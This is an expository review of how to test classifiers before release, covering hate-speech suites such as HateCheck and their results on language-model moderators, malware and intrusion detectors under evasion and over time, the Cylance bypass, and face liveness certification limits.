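*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to hate speech, which it defines as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. To decide what to test, the researchers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems remove posts that quote hate to condemn it, so the suite tests whether classifiers flag such posts.

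The list began with 59 functions. The researchers dropped those that needed images, other languages or surrounding conversation, and those, such as humour, where people disagreed about the right answer. That left 29 functions, 18 for kinds of hateful text and 11 for harmless text that resembles it.

The harmless cases are meant to catch classifiers that react to single words. Röttger and colleagues wrote each one as a contrast to a hateful case, changing as little as possible. "I love immigrants" differs from its hateful counterpart by one word, and a classifier that flags any strong statement about immigrants will get only one of the two right. Other contrasts include counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hate to oppose it, and reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to show pride or friendship.

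Most cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each of 3,901 cases. If fewer than four agreed with a case's intended label, the researchers removed it and every other case from the same template, which left 3,728.

They then tested two versions of BERT, a language model common in research at the time, trained on different collections of labelled tweets. They also tested two commercial services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table gives the share of cases each classifier got right.

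| Test cases | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless cases | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Direct threats | 87.2% | 75.9% | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
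| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

Perspective caught every direct threat but also flagged nearly every sentence saying that a group does not deserve harm. SiftNinja did well on those sentences only because it flagged almost nothing. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because about 69% of the cases are hateful. A classifier that flagged everything would therefore score about 69%, higher than both BERT models (63.2% and 60.2%).

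The templates also allow a fair comparison between groups, because only the group's name changes. The BERT model with the smaller training set got 34.9% of cases about women right and 69% to 74% for every other group. The other BERT model did worst on cases about disabled people, getting 37.1% right. The two models share a design, so their different weaknesses probably come from their training data. Perspective got about 80% right for every group.

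### Audits of commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services in 2024, using larger datasets instead of HateCheck. The next table compares Civil Comments, which consists of long comments with mostly explicit hate, with the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which concentrates on stereotypes and other implied hate.

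| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: misses | SBIC: false positives | SBIC: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five services missed far more hate speech when it was implied. Jigsaw reports AUROC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data, and the auditors measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published. On SBIC they measured 0.74, much lower than a buyer would have expected from Jigsaw's figures.

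Errors also differed by group. ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, has 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The services often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. Microsoft's was especially likely to miss hate against the last two groups.

An invariance test helped explain the false positives. The auditors replaced words for a majority group with words for a minority and compared the scores. Replacing "straight" with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a sample of mistakes that the auditors read, neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% to 27% of false positives, depending on the service, and implied hate accounted for 19% to 28% of misses.

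### Language models as moderators

Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models that follow a written policy. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four recent models. Each scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, so the suite looks nearly solved by that measure.

They then compared groups on 325 hateful templates that exist for all seven. For each group, the excess miss rate is

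excess = miss rate for this group − average miss rate for the other six on the same templates

The model Hy4 Preview missed 30 hateful templates, or about 9%, when they were about women, against about 1% for the same sentences about other groups. The difference was 8.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 Preview's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for sentences about immigrants. Differences in false positives between groups mostly disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. Most of those differences came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

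The models also output explanations for their answers. In 22 of the 30 templates Hy4 missed, its explanation described the sentence about women as personal dislike or denied that it was about a group, though its explanation for another group cited protected status. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but they suggest what to try next. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt, but the gap remained.

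Reclaimed slurs are still difficult for classifiers. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by members of the groups concerned. Agreement with those annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Nearly every system was at or below chance on the slur reclaimed in Black communities. WildGuard, a safety model designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. Social media posts are outside its intended use, but a platform might also use it on them.

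Switching models can replace false alarms with missed harmful content, or the reverse. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven safety benchmarks, several of which go beyond hate speech, and tested small open models on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Models built for moderation flagged fewer harmless items, but several missed more harmful content of kinds their documentation did not cover.

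### Writing cases to fool a particular model

HateCheck is a fixed set, so developers can learn its weak spots, and language can change after the cases are written. *Dynabench* (2021) presents an online platform where people write new cases to try to make a model answer wrongly, with the model responding as they work. For the platform's hate-speech task, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (*Learning from the Worst*, 2020) hired and trained 20 annotators and collected 41,255 entries over four rounds.

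The researchers trained the first model on about 469,000 entries from eleven existing datasets. After each round, they added the new entries to the training data and trained a new model, which the annotators tried to fool in the next round. From the second round on, half the entries were contrast cases, texts that an annotator had changed just enough to reverse the correct label. The scores below are macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on hateful and harmless text and has a maximum of 100.

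| Model attacked | Entries that fooled it | Score on round 1 | Score on round 2 | Score on round 3 | Score on round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 54.7% | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Model 2 | 34.3% | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Model 3 | 27.8% | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Model 4 | 27.7% | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The later models were harder to fool. The annotators were also getting better, so the small change between the last two rounds does not show that progress had stopped.

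Model 1 did worst on the first round's entries, which annotators had written against it, and better on every later round. The later models had trained on first-round entries and scored high on that round's test. A model trained only on first-round entries scored 92.2 on the first round and 47.7 on the third. Changed instructions explain some of these differences, since annotators began drawing on real hateful websites in round three. But a team that uses an adversarial set written against another classifier is partly testing whether its own classifier has the same weaknesses. For a release gate, annotators need to write entries against the candidate classifier.

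A model's score can also depend on who wrote the test cases. Vidgen and colleagues found that a model scored substantially lower on text from annotators whose work was not in its training data, so they drew about half of each test set from such annotators.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. The training data and HateCheck were not fully independent. In the second round, annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses much like HateCheck's functions, and 21 entries matched HateCheck cases except for capitalization and punctuation. So few matches can't explain the gain, but training on the same kinds of sentences may explain much of it.

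Evidence on the wider value of adversarial data is mixed. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) cites a series of studies in which such data made language classifiers more robust. *Hatevolution* (2025) warns that repeated adversarial training can give a model an unrealistic picture of ordinary text. Adversarial data overrepresents unusual cases by design, so a developer should also test the retrained model on ordinary posts.

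### Who decides the correct label

HateCheck leaves out questions on which people disagree, so its results are clear but don't cover some of the hardest decisions moderators face. In the Dynabench rounds, agreement between annotators fell from 0.815 in the second round (where 1 is perfect agreement) to about 0.5 in the next two, when the entries resembled real hate more closely and more of the hate was implied.

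Published labels may also be wrong. When Hartmann and colleagues reread each service's apparent false positives, they judged between 2% and 13% of them to be hateful. For most services, they were unsure about at least as many more. They judged 7% to 12% of the apparent misses to be harmless.

Other errors come from a difference in definitions. Wang and Song's four models were all wrong on the same case 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. In many of these shared errors, the models flagged abuse of an individual for reasons unrelated to any group, which HateCheck labels as not hateful. A platform that bans all personal abuse would want those flags. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that language models often disagree markedly with one another about the same content, so a platform can't settle its definition by asking a model.

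The platform has to write its policy first and then relabel the suite to match. Members of the targeted group are the obvious people to ask about reclaimed slurs, but their answers also depend on who is speaking. Chance and Chang's annotators judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group. A classifier given only the text can't verify that assumption, and the same words from an outsider could be abuse.

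### What short, clean sentences leave out

HateCheck's cases average nine words, and each can be understood on its own, whereas real posts can depend on a picture, an earlier message or a new code word. Newer suites fill some of the gaps. *FBHM* (2026) applies functional tests to hateful memes, and *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests hostility worded to comply with a platform's policy. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors perform poorly on hate speech written by newer language models. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, but it omits reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

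Even on a function that the suite tests, classifiers can do better in the suite than in real use. All four early classifiers got at least 98% of HateCheck's harmless swearing right. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined real tweets in several languages, using the best available classifier for each. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were profane or aggressive without attacking a protected group. These were different classifiers, but it would be unwise to expect 98% accuracy on harmless swearing in real use. The study also tested GPT-5.1, and concluded that full automation in any of the languages would either remove a lot of harmless content or leave up a lot of hate.

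Röttger and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the suite has "negative predictive power", meaning that a good score shows only that one particular weakness is absent, and they intended it to be used alongside tests on real posts. A bad score is much more informative. Perspective flagged 96% of sentences that reject harm to a group, which no missing context could justify, and a developer who sees that figure knows what to repair. HateCheck also exposed the weakness on women in a BERT model, and five years later the same templates exposed it in language models whose overall scores did not reveal it.

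### Setting conditions for each function

A gate that required 75% overall accuracy on HateCheck would have passed Perspective, which scored 76.6% overall but 3.8% on negated hate. It is safer to set a minimum for each function and each group, based on what happens to flagged posts. A forum that deletes flagged posts automatically has good reason to hold back a classifier that fails on counter-speech. If staff read every flagged post first, the forum might accept that failure and be stricter about missed threats.

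Each function has only 30 to 189 cases, and many of them are near copies. A typical function has 140 cases, made by applying 20 templates to seven groups. If a classifier gets all 140 right, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2% on its error rate. But if the seven versions of a template nearly always succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 20 tests and a bound of 15%. The suite is therefore too imprecise to support a minimum accuracy of 97% on one function, but a minimum of 80% would still have caught most of the failures in the first table.

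A release gate should include a harmless contrast for every type of hateful case it tests. Testers could also score the cases in pairs, giving credit only when a classifier labels both correctly. Wang and Song found that this added little for their models, because the pair score was within 0.008 of the value predicted from the separate accuracies on hateful and harmless cases. Reporting both accuracies is usually enough.

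The contrasts matter most after a repair. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It handled reclaimed slurs better largely because it became more lenient about slurs in general. A gate that reran only the reclaimed cases would have approved the change without checking how much more abuse the model let through.

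## Malware and intrusion detectors against attackers who adapt

Malware authors profit from getting past a detector, whereas people who post hate speech seldom earn anything by getting past a filter. Malware authors can also buy the same antivirus products as their victims and change a file until those products accept it. A release gate for a malware detector therefore has to estimate how well the detector will perform once attackers adapt to it.

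A program altered to evade a detector must still run and do its damage, and altered network traffic must still carry out the attack. Attackers' changes are restricted by this requirement rather than by a small limit on distance from the original input. Security companies also keep dated records of real attacks, so researchers can train a detector on one year's malware and check whether it would have caught the next year's.

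### Altered attacks and new attacks

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic and flags attacks. Nobody can test it on attacks that do not exist yet, so some researchers test it on altered versions of known attacks instead. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, planned to do the same and included unseen types of attack only to check that the altered attacks behaved like new ones. The altered attacks behaved differently, and that difference became the subject of the study.

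The data come from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of five days of network traffic. Each record, called a flow, summarises one exchange between two computers in 82 numbers, such as its duration and the number of packets sent. Zaro removed about 385,000 flows, nearly all exact duplicates that could otherwise have appeared in both the training and the test data.

Zaro trained four detectors: a random forest and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, and a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer, which are neural networks. Zaro set each detector's decision threshold at the score that only 1% of a separate set of 20,000 harmless flows exceeded, so all four have a false positive rate of about 1%.

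In the perturbation test, the attacker could change only the 42 numbers that depend on what his own computer sends. The budget of 0.2, measured on a logarithmic scale, let him roughly double a typical number, for example by sending 189 packets instead of 99. Zaro ran several attacks, including PGD and a black-box search that keeps any change lowering the detector's score, and reported the lowest detection rate from any of them.

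The second test is leave-one-family-out. For each of six attack families, Zaro removed all of that family's flows from the training data, retrained the detector, reset the threshold and measured how much of the missing family the detector caught. The table gives average detection rates over five runs.

| Test traffic | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, unaltered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
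| Known attacks, worst perturbation | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Unseen: denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Unseen: distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Unseen: port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Unseen: password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Unseen: botnets | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Unseen: web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
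| Average of unseen families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The FT-Transformer caught 94.6% of known attacks under the worst perturbation, but on average only 22.8% of attacks from a family it had not trained on. Distributed denial of service, in which many computers flood a target at once, raised that average considerably, and across the other five families it was about 7%. Distributed attacks probably resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks still in the training data.

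The two tree-based detectors, random forest and XGBoost, both kept 99.7% detection under perturbation, so a robustness score would not have helped a buyer choose between them either. But random forest caught nearly twice as much unseen traffic as XGBoost.

High robustness scores for image classifiers often came from a weak search. Zaro checked for this problem in the tree-based detectors by running an exact search on up to 200 flows per family. The search proved that for at least 99.8% of the flows, no permitted change would get them past the detector. The neural networks have no such proof. Their scores are also somewhat lenient, because Zaro took the lowest rate under any single attack instead of combining the attacks as AutoAttack does. A stricter count would narrow the FT-Transformer's 72-point gap but probably not close it.

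Depending on the test, 74% to 93% of the altered flows were impossible because they broke a rule of arithmetic. For example, the bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes and the duration. Ruling out impossible inputs made little difference here, though it had completely changed the result at CERN. When Zaro recalculated the dependent numbers after every step, the FT-Transformer's worst-case detection fell from 94.6% to 93.2%.

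### Variation between runs

Each of the five runs used a different seed, a number that sets the experiment's random choices, such as which flows go into training. Detection of some unseen families varied widely between seeds. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four. Random forest caught more than 80% of port scans with two seeds and about 25% with the other three. A gate that required 80% detection of unseen port scans would have passed or failed the same design depending on the seed, so the developer has to test the exact trained copy that will be deployed. The botnet and web-attack figures come from only 221 and 32 flows per run, and Zaro draws no conclusions from them individually.

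Reporting only AUROC would have hidden most of these failures. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans because it ranked them above most harmless traffic, but it caught only about 10% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Two detectors trained only on harmless traffic, which should in theory flag anything unusual, also missed most attacks, catching 10.5% and 4.6% on average.

A false positive rate of 1% is already lenient, since Axelsson calculated that the rate needed to be about a thousand times lower. A stricter threshold could not improve detection of unseen families and might reduce it.

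Zaro repeated the experiment with three of the detectors on a second dataset, where random forest caught 83.3% of unseen traffic, XGBoost 71.0% and the 1D-CNN 28.5%. All three kept more than 96% detection under perturbation. The gap between detection under perturbation and detection of unseen traffic therefore appears on both datasets, though its size varies a good deal. Zaro recommends reporting robustness and detection of unseen families separately, and giving the detection results for every seed at a fixed, realistic false positive rate. Testing tree-based detectors requires attacks that query the model, since these detectors have no gradient to follow. The tests take little computing time; the main experiment, with all its retraining, took 76 minutes on one graphics processor.

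### Malware that antivirus products missed

Zaro's families are broad types of attack, so leaving one out is a severe test. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a test from malware that had already evaded detection. They collected 3.2 million files first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. After at least 30 days, they checked the products' verdicts again and counted a file as malicious if five or more unrelated products now flagged it, and as harmless if none did.

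Joyce and colleagues built a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first, and kept it out of the training data. They trained a standard tree-based detector on the first 52 weeks of ordinary files and tested it on the last 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of ordinary malware at a 1% false positive rate.

The next table compares results on the ordinary and challenge sets. PR AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is the average share of flags that are correct as the detector catches more of the malware, with a maximum of 1. The last row shows a second detector, trained only on Android files.

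| Files | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, challenge | PR AUC, ordinary | PR AUC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9969 | 0.9542 | 0.9971 | 0.5722 |
| 64-bit Windows | 0.9983 | 0.9424 | 0.9985 | 0.3214 |
| PDF | 0.9878 | 0.7804 | 0.9901 | 0.6145 |
| Android | 0.9726 | 0.8700 | 0.9737 | 0.7644 |
| Android, specialised detector | 0.9868 | 0.9101 | 0.9877 | 0.2374 |

The fall in PR AUC from 0.9971 to 0.5722 exaggerates how much worse the detector does on the challenge test, because half the files in the ordinary test are malicious but only about 2% in the challenge test. If a detector caught 94.48% of malware with 1% false positives on both tests, 99% of the files it flagged would be malicious in the ordinary test and 66% in the challenge test, even though the malware was no harder to detect. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of malicious files. It shows that the detector ranked a harmless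 file above a malicious one in 0.3% of pairs in the ordinary test and 4.6% in the challenge test, about 15 times as often.

The Android rows would make a release decision difficult. The specialised detector scores better on ordinary files by both measures, so a developer would probably choose it, but its PR AUC on the challenge files is less than a third of the general detector's. There are only 256 challenge files, so the difference needs confirming on a larger set.

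Joyce and colleagues also tested 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. Against the same harmless files, PR AUC was 0.8992, well above the challenge set's 0.5722 even though malware was rarer in this test. Files that antivirus products had missed were therefore harder to detect than files from a new family. A malware family is a much narrower group than "port scans" or "denial of service", and a new family may share much with older ones. This could explain why these results are so much better than Zaro's.

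Antivirus verdicts supply the labels, so the challenge set cannot include malware that every product kept missing. The most successful evasions may therefore be mislabeled as harmless. As with ImageNet-A, a score on the challenge set does not estimate the miss rate in service. But testers can use the set to compare detectors with a few thousand files, whereas ordinary malware would reveal differences between them only in a very large test.

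### Training on the past and testing on the future

EMBER2024 keeps its files in chronological order, but many studies shuffle theirs before splitting them into training and test sets. The detector then trains on some malware newer than the malware it is tested on, which could never happen in deployment. Malware also comes in families of close variants, and shuffling usually puts at least one variant of each family into the training data.

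In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) trained and tested two well-known malware detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They measured F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. With shuffled data, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, they scored 0.47 and 0.36.

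Few companies would go four years without retraining a detector, so this is an extreme test. Drebin's F1 averaged 0.75 in the first three months, so for a detector with frequent updates the loss from shuffling looks closer to 0.10 than to 0.38. The decline after that was uneven, with scores of 0.62 in the last three months of the first year, 0.31 early in the third year, 0.55 late in the fourth and 0.14 at the end. A gate with a minimum F1 of 0.70 would have passed Drebin for nine months and then failed it, so a pass on this kind of test should come with a date for the next test.

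Kan and colleagues give three rules for a fair test. All training files must be older than all test files. Harmless and malicious files must come from the same period, because otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware, because that share can change a detector's score substantially. One version of Drebin scored 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were.

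The loss in performance over time varies between fields. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that a Windows malware detector fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months, a far gentler decline than on Android. *SEROA* (2026) tested three classifiers that identify which service encrypted traffic belongs to, and their scores dropped from above 90% on shuffled data to roughly 75% on data in chronological order.

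A single split by time can also mislead. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) describes "temporal luck", in which a detector's score depends on the date chosen for the split. In one set of apps, every detector did worse in 2016–2017 than in 2017–2018, and in the other three configurations the order was reversed. The paper recommends averaging over several splits. Shuffled tests can still show whether a detector can learn the task at all, but *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that only a split by time tests how well it would work once deployed.

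### The Cylance bypass

In 2019 an outside team showed how a commercial detector could do well on real malware and still be easy to fool. The detector was an antivirus product from Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry, that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, quotes the company's claim that AI "can truly predict attacks by weeks, months, or even years ahead".

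On July 18, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a method for bypassing Cylance's malware classifier. Its researchers had found that the classifier relied too heavily on features typical of one harmless program. By adding harmless material to a malware file, they could make the classifier accept it without changing what the malware did. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all ten leading malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Loeb criticised Skylight for publishing without first warning Cylance.

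BlackBerry (2019) replied three days later, confirming the flaw but denying that the bypass was universal. It said the bypass defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Its internal tests put the bypass's success rate at 50%. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT/CC, 2019) gives the reported rate as about 85%. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, thought the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort at either rate. At 50%, an attacker with five independent files would get at least one through 97% of the time.

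BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent organisation, to test the repaired product. SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's technique and some others. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the product had detected every variant. That is good evidence that the original method no longer worked, but the announcement does not give the number of files, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the miss rate. CERT/CC had also expected the patch to stop the published method but thought the remaining features would almost certainly let attackers find another.

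A test on new malware, even one that kept the files in time order, could have missed this flaw because those files would not have contained the harmless material. An invariance test of the kind CheckList uses would have been more likely to find it. Such a test would add harmless content to malware that the detector catches and require the same verdict. Loeb suggests that the developers had trained the product not to flag that one program, perhaps because it had caused too many false positives. If so, the fix for false positives introduced the flaw, and a release gate should have rerun the tests for missed malware afterward.

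### What real attackers do

Skylight's researchers were professionals looking for a weakness, and it is harder to find out what criminals do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. NIST cites this study for its 100 adversarial samples.

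In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. The researchers looked through about half before they had 100 that seemed deliberately evasive. The rest were unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. Attackers had changed the styling of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. Some pages combined several of these tricks, which phishers have used for decades.

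Apruzzese and colleagues admit that, without asking the attacker, they cannot prove how a given page was made. The analysts also received only pages that left the detector uncertain, whereas a successful optimised attack would tend to produce a page that the detector accepted with confidence. The study is therefore strong evidence that crude methods are common and often effective, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

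In a 2021 competition, entrants tried to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winning pair needed only 320 queries, but they relied on expert knowledge of web pages and submitted their last entry after 42 days. A single person finished third with 608 queries in 12 days. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, which were automated and probably took little human effort. Papers that measure the effort of an attack in queries leave out human labour, which may be most of what a real attack requires.

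A real attacker usually has to get past more than a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, which check for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and only then examine the content of a post. A spammer who fails doesn't know which layer stopped him. A gate that tests only the content classifier may therefore underestimate the whole system's protection.

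Later work disagrees about how reassuring the lack of gradient attacks is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that such attacks are impractical against intrusion detectors, because outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor query it, and that simple changes made blindly are the more practical threat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the same argument about malware by noting that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. Both positions can be right, because an attacker needs feedback, which is easier to get from some detectors than others. An attacker can buy an antivirus product and test files on it repeatedly, but may never learn what a company's network detector flagged.

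### Preparing for better attackers

Even if criminals use crude methods now, a detector that resists only those methods may fail when the methods improve. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote that optimising an attack is cheap, but building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious signature is expensive. He asked why a company should prioritise such attacks when so many simpler ones already work. Spending a security budget on the simpler attacks first is sensible while the tool is expensive to build, but that cost can fall. One skilled person can also find a weakness that others can exploit. CERT/CC warned that unsophisticated attackers could use the Cylance flaw once Skylight had described it.

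Worst-case tests are useful for malware detectors because attackers get feedback and can share what they find. But the results only cover the changes that the test allowed, and an attacker who can't succeed with small changes to an old attack can use a different one. Zaro's tree-based detectors were almost perfect against changes within the test's budget, as both proof and search showed, but they missed 24% and 60% of traffic from unseen families.

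*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018), which questions the focus on tiny perturbations, suggests starting with simple attackers. A detector that fails against random changes will also fail against an expert who can make the same changes deliberately. The paper also proposes withholding some kinds of change from the developers. For a malware gate, the testers could publish half of their methods for altering files, keep the other half secret, and compare the miss rates. A much higher miss rate on the secret half would mean that the developers had blocked the published methods without making the detector much harder to fool.

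## Thresholds set from outside: face liveness certification and the EU AI Act

A company that sells a malware detector usually decides for itself how good the detector must be before release. For some other classifiers, an industry body or a law sets the conditions. Face liveness detectors must stay below published error limits to earn certain certificates. The European Union's AI Act requires robustness from a much wider range of systems but doesn't set a numerical threshold.

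### What a liveness test measures

When someone opens a bank account from home, the bank's software may compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity card. A fraudster could hold a picture of the victim up to the camera, which is called a presentation attack. A liveness detector is a classifier that decides whether the camera is facing a live person or a copy, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask.

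Makers of face and fingerprint sensors used to report how often a sensor accepted a random stranger and how often it rejected its owner. Neither figure accounts for an active attacker, so Google added a measure of how often a sensor accepts a copy of the owner's face, finger or voice (Android Developers Blog, 2018).

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test for such attacks and report the results. It groups them into types, called species. Attacks of one type use copies made by the same method from different people's faces. The standard defines two error rates for a liveness detector:

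- APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the miss rate for one type of attack.
- BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the false positive rate, meaning the share of genuine users that the detector flags.

The tester calculates the miss rate separately for each attack type and takes the highest as the result for attackers of a given ability. An average could hide one kind of mask that often works, and a fraudster who found that mask would use only it.

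ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't set a pass threshold. Certification schemes add their own.

### The limits in FIDO and Android

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, certifies face verification systems of the kind a bank would use. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) requires an accredited laboratory to enrol 15 people and copy each person's face using 14 attack types, six from the easier Level A and eight from the harder Level B. The laboratory tries each copy ten times, for 150 attempts per attack type and 2,100 in all. The system may accept at most 7% of the attempts of any one type, or 10 out of 150, and at most 4% of all attempts, or 84 out of 2,100.

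A system could meet either limit and still fail the other. If it accepted 84 attempts with one kind of mask and no others, it would meet the overall limit even though that mask worked 56% of the time. If it accepted ten attempts of every type, it would meet the limit for each type but accept 140 attempts in total.

These figures cover the whole system, so a copy has to both fool the liveness detector and match the victim's face. A weak liveness detector can therefore pass if the face matcher is strict, and a buyer who wants to combine the detector with a different matcher can't rely on the result.

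Android sorts biometric sensors into three classes. Only Class 3 sensors may unlock cryptographic keys for third-party apps, which can't use Class 1 sensors at all. The table compares the highest attack success rates per attempt that Android and the FIDO Alliance allow. FIDO authenticators are devices or components that let a user log in, for example with a fingerprint.

| Certificate or class | All attacks together | Level A | Level B | Any single attack type |
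|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO face verification | 4% | no separate limit | no separate limit | 7% |
| FIDO authenticators, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | no separate limit | no separate limit | no separate limit | 7% |
| FIDO authenticators, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | no separate limit | no separate limit | no separate limit | 15% |
| Android Class 3 | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Android Class 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
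| Android Class 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

A system can therefore qualify for Class 3, Android's strongest class, even if a mask fools it 40% of the time, as long as most other attacks fail. Google strongly recommends a limit of 7% for each attack type in this class but doesn't require it. When Google published the specifications, critics cited in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* objected even to the 7% average and said strong protection should mean something closer to 1%.

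The two schemes also differ in how they count attempts where the sensor can't capture a usable image of the copy. FIDO counts these as failed attacks, whereas Android leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with one kind of mask, the sensor captures nothing usable in 50 of them, and 8 of the other 100 succeed. The success rate is 5.3% by FIDO's method and 8% by Android's, so the same results would meet a 7% limit under FIDO's method but not under Android's.

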